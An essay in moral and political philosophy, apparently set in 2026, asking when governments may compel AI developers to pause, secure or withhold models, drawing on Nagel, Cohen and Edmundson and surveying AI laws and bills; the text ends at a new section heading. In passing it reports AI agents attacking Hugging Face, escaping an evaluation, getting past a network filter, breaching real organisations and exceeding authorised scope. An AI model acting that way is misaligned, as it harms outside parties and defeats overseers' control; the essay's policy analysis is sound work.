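# When may states compel safety costs that developers would not volunteer?

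## What frontier developers pay for safety by choice and what the law already demands

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Their models write software, search computer networks for weaknesses and help with laboratory biology, and a failure or misuse of any of these abilities can hurt people who have no dealings with the company. To reduce this risk, developers bear safety costs in the form of money, delay, lost revenue or lost freedom of action. They accept some of these costs through voluntary commitments, which are measures they announce for themselves and no law enforces. Governments compel other costs by law, under threat of a fine, an injunction or another penalty.

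May a state compel a developer to bear a safety cost that the developer had no duty to bear voluntarily? The question is more puzzling because some developers ask to be regulated.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case of a developer that declines to wait alone but asks for a law that might make every large developer wait. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Four months later, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asked governments to put binding duties on every large developer and argued for "a way to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. One remedy it suggests to lawmakers is a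 ban on deploying further models until the developer has corrected a violation. Such a ban would delay a company that depends on its next model, and the law could impose the same delay on its rivals.

Other developers have taken similar positions. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, which Khan (2026) examines in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump responded by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). A reasonable person could share his suspicion about their motives. But whatever the motives,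 a moral question remains. If Anthropic does nothing wrong by declining to wait alone, it is unclear what entitles Congress to make it wait.

### What developers gave up in 2026

Safety measures differ a good deal in how much they burden a company. Testing and outside audits of the tests are usually the least burdensome. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Hosting evaluators takes staff time and exposes some company secrets.

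Security can cost more. A developer has to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief could copy and run them. It also has to restrict how its own staff use the model. OpenAI bore such a cost in August, when it paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, wherever that work fell short of strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Restricting a model's release is also costly, because the developer has paid to train an ability that it mostly cannot sell. When OpenAI began to roll out Astra in September, it limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios described in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

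Pauses cost even more, because the developer keeps paying for staff and chips while competitors move ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026 after accidents. Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had responded with a wider pause, saying it would pause other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, as the Press Trust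 of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI made the restart conditional on additional safeguards and gave no date.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

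The largest safety cost a developer can take on is to abandon a model and write off what it spent. The closest example in 2026 is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release publicly in October but shelved because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, and Reuters carried it as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Shelving the release doesn't destroy the model, and OpenAI may still sell it or build on it.

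These episodes show that a company can bear some delay that its rivals do not share, contrary to a crude version of the developers' complaint that it can bear none. But the pauses with a known end lasted only weeks, and they came after the companies' own systems had gained access to other people's computers, when customers, investigators and insurers would all have been asking questions. They are therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would hold back a profitable model for many months over a risk that had not yet materialised. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations argued in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and asked for binding government standards.

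### What the law compels

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is the most far-reaching of the laws in force. A company that places a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can do, and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

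The European Commission may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. Under the Act's original timetable, this power began on 2 August 2026. The Commission may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and may impose the same fines if the provider ignores the request.

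California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, ordinarily within 15 days. They must not retaliate against whistleblowers. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the law and praised it for preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures. Developers write their own frameworks and decide, within wide limits, how much safety to commit to, but California can penalise them for departing from those commitments.

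New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so at the end of 2026 developers are still preparing for it. It covers roughly the same large developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it requires them to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Tam also notes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

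CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. The American statutes mostly impose the smaller kinds of cost, largely ones that leading developers were already bearing, and force developers that lag behind to catch up. None of the duties described above lets an American state order a developer to withhold a dangerous model.

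In June 2026 Washington forced a delay using a law made for other purposes. On 10 June Anthropic urged Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). Two days later US export controls forced it to cut off access to two of its models. The government cited a jailbreak, a way of talking a model past its safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious it was and argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Also in June, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its model GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The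 Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* called the result a de facto licensing scheme.

Anthropic was not necessarily inconsistent in asking for compulsion one week and objecting to it the next. It had proposed a review process that would treat equally capable models alike and give the developer quick access to a judge, whereas it objected to an order against one company under export law. Still, the episode helps show how much a developer has agreed to when it says it favours binding rules.

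The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary commitment, signed on 29 September by President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A signatory that drops its auditor breaks its commitment and may damage its reputation, but courts cannot enforce the accord.

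### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would let the government stop a model, and they differ in whom they reach and in what has to happen first.

| Proposal | Who falls under it | When the government may block a model | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, and more again above $5 billion and $10 billion | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Secretary of Commerce | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order |
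| AI Kill Switch Act | Operators earning at least $500 million a year from systems whose computing would cost over $100 million | After an incident such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, resistance to shutdown or loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | In its June framework: models above 10^25 operations, plus over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | In its June framework: fines that scale with global revenue |

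The most developed of the three is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The FRONTIER Act differs from SB 53 because an outsider would judge whether the developer is safe enough, as well as whether it has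 kept its own promises. Each violation of these duties could cost a developer $1 million per day.

If the verification organisation concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The risk must come from the model helping with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order, which needs a written finding, expires after 90. The secretary may renew a final order only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary bears the burden of justifying the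 order, and can then go to court.

One clause in the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power and money by regulation, but not lower them. This looks like a mistake, or at least a gamble. Anthropic's framework notes that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If it does, thresholds that can only rise will miss some developers of dangerous models.

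The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require covered companies to maintain the technical means to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means, in proportion to the danger, but only after a determination that an incident has occurred. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, while the order stays in force, and could seek review in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

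The list of incidents covers any case of a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, but it excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion may apply to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during a cyber evaluation. Lawyers could argue that the attack fell outside the test because the agents had broken out of it, but the text does not settle the point.

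Anthropic's own draft became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only for an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model, which would seem to close the route the administration took in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both judgements seem right, because the draft would bind Anthropic to more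 than any American statute now does but would make it very hard for the government to block a model.

Other proposals go further or are less settled. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently forbid systems that outperform humans at most intellectual tasks and temporarily halt some advanced development for everyone. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In mid-September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that a Senate group including the majority leader, John Thune, was working on a duty of care that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill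 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

None of this was law when the 2026 election season ended. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. The first version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on frontier risk, but the revision she outlined on 19 November would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress sits in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.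 Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Lieu to press on with his bill, but warns that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain with Republicans holding the White House.

### Duty, supererogation and compulsion

Whether a government would be right to pass any of these bills depends partly on a few moral terms that people tend to use interchangeably.

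A duty is something a person ought to do and would be wrong not to do. Someone who borrows a neighbour's ladder, for example, has a duty to return it. A pro tanto duty holds unless a weightier reason overrides it, and most everyday duties are of this kind. Someone who misses a promised lunch with a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital has done nothing wrong, but the promise still counted for something, and they owe the friend a phone call. An act is supererogatory if it is good to do but no duty requires it. Giving a kidney to a stranger is the usual example, because we admire it but don't blame people for not doing it.

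An enforceable duty is one that somebody else, normally a public authority, may rightly make a person perform, such as a borrower's duty to repay a bank. Compulsion is making people do something by law, with a penalty if they don't, as when the police fine a driver for not wearing a seat belt. Whether a duty is enforceable is a moral question, separate from whether a state actually compels people to perform it. States have compelled people to do things that nobody had any right to demand of them, and they leave many enforceable duties unenforced because the courts have more important work.

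A commitment is voluntary if no law enforces it and supererogatory if it goes beyond what the developer owes others, so a voluntary commitment may still be a duty. The record of 2026 is easy to misread if one confuses the two. No statute ordered OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company that has watched a model step outside its authorised scope plausibly owes other people some restraint. In that case OpenAI did its duty and deserves only a little praise. A long solo pause on a model with no known fault, while rivals carry on, looks more like a supererogatory act. On that reading, Anthropic may have been entitled to drop its promise to pause alone. But then a statute that imposes the same pause forces Anthropic to do what it could otherwise have refused without wronging anyone, and Congress cannot justify the statute by saying that the company was neglecting its duty.

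## Can people be made to do what they need not do unasked?

In "Libertarianism without Foundations" (1975), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel claimed that it is sometimes right to force people to do something they would otherwise have no duty to do. For example, he thought that a state may tax people to support the poor, even though it would be unreasonable to insist that they give the same amount voluntarily if there were no such tax.

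Nagel was answering Robert Nozick, a libertarian who opposed redistributive taxes. Nozick argued that if helping the badly off mattered so much, private charity could do it, and that the only reason to prefer taxes was that they also take money from people who don't want to give. Nagel replied that even people who are happy to pay a tax may reasonably refuse to give the money on their own. Giving voluntarily requires hard decisions, which he thought placed "excessive demands on the will", whereas a tax requires no decision. A voluntary giver also faces an assurance problem, in which each party would do its share if it were sure that enough others would do theirs. Someone who gives while others keep their money also suffers a relative disadvantage, the loss a party suffers against its rivals (or its neighbours, in Nagel's example) when it alone bears a cost.

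Nagel added that most people put up with compulsory taxes without feeling wronged, but would feel justified in refusing an appeal for the same sum. That is probably true, but people often feel justified in refusing what they owe, so this feeling doesn't show whether they have a duty to give.

### The rich egalitarian

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up among communists, a few of them very rich. In *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, from his Gifford Lectures, he asked how people can believe that justice requires equality, keep far more money than an equal society would leave them, and still maintain that they live up to their principles. He was puzzled by those who claim a justification, meaning that they do nothing wrong by keeping the money. A rich egalitarian who says "I ought to give more, but I'm no saint" is instead offering an excuse, and may well be sincere.

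Cohen remembered hearing Harold Lever, a millionaire Labour politician, take calls on a phone-in show when the party was in danger of insolvency. A caller asked why Lever didn't pay off the debt himself, since he would still have plenty left. Lever did not answer, and the host treated the question as impertinent. Cohen thought it was a good question, whatever the answer should have been. Similarly, someone could ask a developer that calls on Congress to make it wait why it doesn't wait voluntarily.

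Cohen rejected the argument about the will by distinguishing cost from difficulty. Writing a large cheque, for example, costs a great deal but is easy. A person who finds it a strain to decide to give every month can sign a single standing order at the bank. Cohen allowed that the prospect of losing the money makes signing a little unpleasant. But he thought people exaggerate the unpleasantness by confusing it with the loss itself, which is the same whether they give the money or the state takes it.

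He also imagined a ballot paper with a standing order beside it. The vote counts only if it decides the election for an egalitarian party. The standing order takes effect only if that party loses, and it is for exactly the amount the party would have taken in tax. Anyone prepared to cast the vote can hardly refuse to sign the order on the grounds that it requires too much willpower, since both require the same willpower.

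This seems decisive against the argument about the will, especially for companies. A board can decide once to hold back a model, and the staff then carry out the decision. If waiting is hard for a developer, that is because it stands to lose money and position.

*If You're an Egalitarian … So What?* (Pleasants 2023) discusses a better version of the worry, the objection that Cohen's view demands too much even in a just society. A personal duty to promote equality has no clear limit, so a conscientious citizen would have to keep asking what salary to accept, how much to save and how much to give away. A law sets an amount, and it could likewise set how secure a model must be before release, which a developer's conscience leaves open. But vagueness excuses a developer only in borderline cases, not when it knows its security is poor.

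Cohen took relative disadvantage more seriously. If Johnny's father buys him a new bicycle, Molly's father may struggle to explain to her why he gave away money that could have bought her one too. A general tax spares him this problem because it also leaves the other parents with less to spend. Cohen thought this point had some substance but did not estimate how much. He also conceded that some rich egalitarians might do more for equality by keeping their money and the influence it buys. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument to defend staying at the frontier. The argument could be sound, but it is also the one that a self-deceived developer would find most attractive.

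Pleasants notes that philosophers have given this puzzle much less attention than they have given Cohen's account of a just society. One later reply, *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't be so Rich*, concludes that even moderately rich egalitarians must donate their excess income.

### Edmundson's three propositions

William Edmundson, a philosopher of law at Georgia State University, turned Cohen's worry into a general test of Nagel's claim. Edmundson (2013), in *Ought We to Do What We Ought to be Made to Do?*, asked whether three propositions can ever be true together of the same person and the same act:

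1. Somebody, such as the state, ought to make the person do it.
2. Nobody makes the person do it.
3. The person has no duty to do it.

If Nagel is right, some cases satisfy all three. Edmundson thinks that no case does, or at least none that would comfort a rich egalitarian. If no case does, people ought to do unasked whatever the state ought to make them do. The puzzle also arises over things other than money. Edmundson, drawing on the philosopher Saul Smilansky, mentions an older professor who thinks that a just university would make her retire to free a job for someone younger, but that she has no duty to retire unless someone makes her.

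Edmundson later published that draft as *Ought We To Do What We Ought To Be Made To Do?* (2015), a chapter in a Cambridge volume on law and practical reasoning, with a new subtitle that names Nagel as well as Cohen. In *Reasons and Intentions in Law and Practical Agency*, a review of the volume, Jonathan Crowe finds the conclusion very plausible. He says that if you think someone has a duty to make you do something, and they don't make you, you should do it anyway.

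In the draft, the first proposition means that the authorities have both permission and a duty to use force, and the third means that the person lacks even a pro tanto duty. So Nagel's claim fails if the person has any duty at all, even one that other considerations outweigh.

Edmundson's main argument is that forcing people to do something takes reasons strong enough to overcome a presumption in favour of liberty. He thinks that reasons so strong would apply to the people themselves, so an act that matters enough to justify a penalty for not doing it would also matter enough to give them a duty to do it. Hosts ought to see to it that their guests relax, though guests have no duty to relax, but this example doesn't help Nagel because hosts don't (or shouldn't) use force.

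Edmundson tests this on acts that require extreme sacrifice. Pooh the bear gets stuck in the only way out of a cave, with dozens of children behind him. The children can escape only by blowing him out with a blasting cap, which would kill him, and Pooh has the matches. Edmundson says that if the children ought to do it, then Pooh ought to tell them where to find the matches. He suspects that people who recoil from that conclusion doubt that the children may blow Pooh up at all, in which case the first proposition is false.

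In another case, a soldier discovers that his best friend is a traitor who endangers the whole unit. The soldier could live with shooting him only if an officer ordered it, and the officer won't. Edmundson replies that if a shell killed the officer and left the soldier in command, the soldier's duty would be clear, so it must have been clear before. A reader could resist either verdict. But paying a tax or following a safety rule involves nothing like this, and as Cohen pointed out, an act can be very costly without being hard to bring oneself to do.

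To illustrate relative disadvantage, Edmundson imagines Oliver, who grew up to be a pickpocket in a neighbourhood of prosperous thieves. Oliver comes to believe that stealing is wrong and that the police ought to stop it, but they don't. If he gives up stealing while his neighbours carry on, his family will suffer and his children will lose the schooling that might have let them live honestly. He still has a duty to stop, and that is surely right. But the example is convincing because Oliver takes things that belong to other people. We can infer much less from it about someone who won't make a sacrifice for others when richer neighbours won't either, and whether a developer is more like Oliver or Molly's father is part of what needs deciding.

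Edmundson's example of Kelly is closer to the case of a company among competitors. Kelly attends a rough school where pupils carry pocketknives because the principal neglects to stop them, and a pupil without one is likely to be bullied or assaulted. The principal ought to make everyone leave their knives at home. Edmundson says that even while the principal fails to do this, Kelly has a pro tanto duty not to carry a knife if carrying one is wrong in itself or a valid rule forbids it, though the danger may outweigh that duty. If neither is true, perhaps there ought to be a rule, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to take Kelly's knife away today. Similarly, a school might do well to adopt uniforms, but it would be absurd to send a child home for not wearing one before it has.

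In the first half of that answer, Edmundson agrees that Kelly may, all things considered, carry the knife. He insists only that she has some duty to leave it at home. But Nagel wrote about what people "should do", which sounds more like a final verdict than one consideration that others can outweigh. If Nagel meant the final verdict, Kelly's case supports him, because she does nothing wrong by carrying a knife while everyone else does, and the principal would still be right to disarm the whole school, including her.

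Edmundson asks how a disaster could excuse someone from acting without also defeating the case for making them act. Kelly's case suggests an answer. She would be in danger if she alone disarmed, but a rule that disarmed everyone would remove most of that danger.

A few stranger cases seem to satisfy all three propositions. In one, aliens will destroy an Amazonian tribe unless Bobby forces Allie to break a third person's glasses. Allie would save nobody by breaking them unforced, so she ought to be forced to break them but ought not to break them otherwise. Edmundson accepts the example and suggests tightening the propositions to exclude it. The example is unusual because the force itself has value.

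Other apparent counterexamples depend on ignorance. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs she could give her patient. One is safe but would only partly cure the patient. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and she doesn't know which is which. Her colleague Jack knows and could make her give the complete cure, but doesn't. It seems that he ought to make her give it, although she ought to stick with the safe drug. Edmundson replies that what people ought to do depends on the facts, so Jill ought to give the complete cure, even though we would rightly blame her for gambling on it.

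He treats Smilansky's vaccination case similarly. Luke has a rare condition that makes a compulsory vaccine very dangerous for him, and on vaccination day he finds that officials have mistakenly left him off the list. The mandate will still reach enough other people to stop the epidemic. Luke has no duty to volunteer, but given the facts nobody ought to have vaccinated him either.

A developer's ignorance could matter for AI security too, because a government may know more about who is trying to steal the developer's models. But the government could usually tell the developer, who would then have a reason to act, just as Jill would if Jack explained himself.

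### Acting alone and acting with everyone else

Edmundson's argument is less convincing when an act does little good unless many people do it. He returns to the cave, now blocked by a boulder with a rope around it. Everyone has to pull together to shift it, but the children are too dejected to pull. Pooh has no duty to pull alone, since it would achieve nothing. Edmundson says nobody ought to make him do so, for the same reason.

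Edmundson says much the same about Jonathan, who is tired of carrying a bag of orange peel and wants to throw it into a badly polluted river. Everyone ought to be made to stop dumping things there, but no one is doing anything about it, and one more bag will make no difference. Edmundson argues that if some principle singles Jonathan out, Jonathan ought to keep his bag. If the principle instead applies to Jonathan as one of many people whose cooperation would clean up the river, Edmundson thinks this also gives him a duty.

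An argument about a threshold underlies both cases. Some joint efforts succeed only if a certain number of people take part. If too few do, an individual has no duty to join, but forcing them to join would be just as futile. If enough do, the state may have reason to compel the individual, but the individual also has a duty to join. Edmundson concludes that a case of this kind can satisfy all three propositions only if the threshold for the duty differs from the threshold for the use of force.

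But one threshold is enough if force changes how many people take part. Suppose the river recovers only if 900 of the 1,000 people who live along it stop dumping, and 50 have stopped so far. If Jonathan stopped too, it would make no difference. A law that made all 1,000 stop would take them past the threshold, and his restraint would then help clean the river. The third proposition describes Jonathan's situation without the law, but the first recommends a law that would change it. Edmundson holds the number of participants fixed while asking whether to compel one person. That is the right way to assess an order against Jonathan alone, but Nagel was defending a tax on everybody.

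Edmundson makes the same mistake about assurance. He quotes John Rawls, who wrote that people do their share in just schemes when they believe that enough others will do theirs, and that normally only "a binding rule effectively enforced" can give them that belief. Edmundson infers that a person without this assurance has no duty under the scheme. He then asks how the scheme could permit anyone to compel that person when a condition for applying it is missing. But Rawls answers this in the passage Edmundson quotes, because enforcement provides the missing assurance.

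The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traditional defence of public coercion, which is that it makes private cooperation possible among people who are not connected by affection or kinship. Some defenders of limited government accept a version of this argument. *Taxation with Representation* (2005), for example, justifies taxes by the need to overcome coordination problems.

Edmundson comes closest to granting the point when he discusses legal authority. Before a country has any rule of the road, nobody has a duty to drive on the left, and nobody ought to force drivers to do so. If the act is instead described as "driving on whichever side the law chooses", the state may enforce it, but drivers also have a duty to do it once the law has chosen. Describing an act concretely enough to remove the duty also removes the case for force, which Edmundson calls the foregrounding effect.

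Suppose driving on the right is so much safer that the government ought to require it, but the law requires driving on the left or there is no rule. No driver has a duty to switch to the right alone. Edmundson at first calls this a Nagel case but then takes it back, partly because he doubts that reasons of mere policy could make it wrong not to have the rule. He also compares the case with airlines. If the government ought to forbid airlines to carry certain flammable items, he says, then airlines ought not to carry them even while the law allows it.

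He is right about the airlines, but we can't infer much about the driver from them. An airline that refuses dangerous cargo makes its own flights safer whatever other airlines do, whereas a driver who switches to the other side of the road alone will probably kill somebody. So we can accept that the airline has a duty before the law requires it and still think that the driver doesn't.

This is only a partial defense of Nagel. Suppose a state taxes every rich person except one, whose file has gone missing. It seems that she still owes her share, or a donation of about the same size, even though nobody is forcing her, and Edmundson says as much about people whom patchy enforcement happens to miss. Her duty depends on the others paying, and force matters because it gets them to pay. According to Cohen, Ronald Dworkin similarly thought that securing equality is a task for the state, but that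 if rich people were somehow magically good at coordinating with one another, they would have to bring it about without being told. A. J. Julius, writing in the same volume as Edmundson, argues (in Crowe's summary) that people solve coordination problems by predicting what others will do, and that the law gives them no new reason to act as they should.

So people's duty to do their share was probably always conditional on enough others doing theirs, and the state may enforce that duty because the law makes sure that enough others will. Nagel's claim is then misleading if taken literally, since people do have a duty to do what the state forces them to do by the time it uses force. But he is still right in practice that the state may make everyone contribute, even though the same people did nothing wrong by holding back before there was a law. Liam Murphy's principle that beneficence never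 demands more than a fair share only limits how much people must give when others don't, so Edmundson can accept it and still insist that they owe the share itself.

### Holding back a model until it is secure

Suppose a developer has finished a new model but can't yet protect its weights against a well-funded criminal group. Securing them to that level would take another three months, during which the developer would have nothing new to sell. On Nagel's view, the three propositions could all be true: the government ought to make the developer wait, the government doesn't, and the developer has no duty to wait. The second is realistic enough in the United States, where neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets the state order such a delay. It is less realistic in Europe, where the AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to protect them against theft.

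If no other company has a model of similar ability, the developer cannot rely on Nagel's claim. Someone who stole the model would gain something that nobody else could supply, and waiting would remove that danger whatever other companies did. Like the airline, the developer then has a duty to wait even without an order, if the danger is bad enough to justify one.

Things are less clear if four rivals have equally capable models with equally poor security. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 20 per cent chance of stealing each of the five models within a year, that the chances are independent, and that proper security would reduce each to 2 per cent. Without better security, the thieves have about a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one model. That falls to 60 per cent if our developer alone secures its model, and to 10 per cent if all five do so. The developer's precaution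 removes about 7 percentage points of risk if it acts alone, but about 17 if its four rivals have already acted. A law that bound all five would therefore more than double what the developer's own delay achieves, and would also stop its rivals from taking its customers in the meantime.

On these numbers, waiting alone would not be futile, because it would cut the chance of a serious theft by seven percentage points. Cohen makes the same reply to rich people who call their possible gifts a drop in the ocean: an effect can be small compared with the whole problem and still matter. (The developer's plea would be stronger if thieves just moved on to the easiest target, since acting alone would then achieve much less.) So the developer probably has a pro tanto duty to wait even in this case. That duty might be outweighed by the relative disadvantage of waiting alone, which game theorists model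 in detail and which a general law would mostly remove.

If Edmundson is right, the state may compel a developer to delay a release only if the developer already owes the delay. A developer that asks for a compulsory delay but releases its model while it waits for Congress is therefore either breaching a duty, though its rivals' behaviour may partly excuse it, or asking for an unjustified law. Both conclusions are awkward for Anthropic, which no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead but wants binding duties on all large developers. Opponents of regulation can more easily say that developers don't owe the delay, but they then have to hold that the danger is too small, or the delay too ineffective, to justify force.

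The argument has a gap if we use it this way. Edmundson considers only cases in which the authorities have a duty to use force, and leaves aside those in which they may use it but needn't. Legislatures often face the second kind. He does say that even permission requires very strong reasons, so the dilemma probably carries over, but he hasn't shown that it does.

A developer can't fully avoid the dilemma by pointing out that it asked for the law. Edmundson discusses Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he later demands to be released. If the crew fail to tie him up, all three propositions are arguably true, since the crew had a duty to hold him and he had no duty to stay. But the crew had that duty because Odysseus gave it to them. A developer's request might similarly help to explain why Congress may bind that developer, but it can't explain why Congress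 may bind rivals that asked for nothing, and binding them is the law's main purpose.

Competition offers a more promising way out. Edmundson admits that he has trouble with football, where players who handle the ball unseen play on until the referee whistles. One such player, Sally, arguably ought to be made to give up the ball but has no duty to give it up unasked. He would like to say that she has a pro tanto duty that loyalty to her team outweighs. He adds that a rich person has no such excuse because distributive justice isn't a competitive game.

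The market for frontier models is a competition, as football is, and its executives owe something to their staff and investors. But football's rules exist to make the contest fair, and all the players have accepted the convention that they may play on until the whistle. A security rule protects people outside the market, who never agreed that developers could carry on until someone stopped them.

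A conditional duty is a better answer than either of these. The developer can say that it has a duty to hold back an insecure model if its main rivals hold theirs back too, and that a law would ensure they do. The state then does nothing wrong by making everyone wait, even though the developer was free to refuse to wait alone. This is close to what Anthropic's position requires, and it fits the exception for a significant lead, since a company far ahead gives up less by pausing.

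But a developer that takes this view would have to wait if its rivals all agreed to wait without a law. It also couldn't honestly lobby against a well-designed law that bound all of them, because it gave the lack of such a law as its reason for not waiting. The argument doesn't support an order against one company, such as the export restrictions that made Anthropic cut off two of its models in June. The government would have to justify such an order by the danger of those particular models, as it would with the airline's cargo.

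A developer can't say that its duty to wait depends on what its rivals do if releasing the model would be wrong whatever they did. A thief has to stop stealing even if every other thief in the neighbourhood carries on. The developer first has to show that selling a badly protected model doesn't in itself wrong the people it puts at risk.

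## Costs owed because the developer puts others at risk

A developer that releases a badly protected model imposes a risk on other people, even if no harm occurs. Suppose that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without taking adequate precautions, and that the state may enforce this duty. Then a law that makes the developer secure its model only enforces a duty the developer already had, and Nagel's puzzle doesn't arise. Many safety costs seem to be costs of taking adequate precautions. If so, developers owed them before any law required them.

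### Mill and Nozick on stopping people before they do harm

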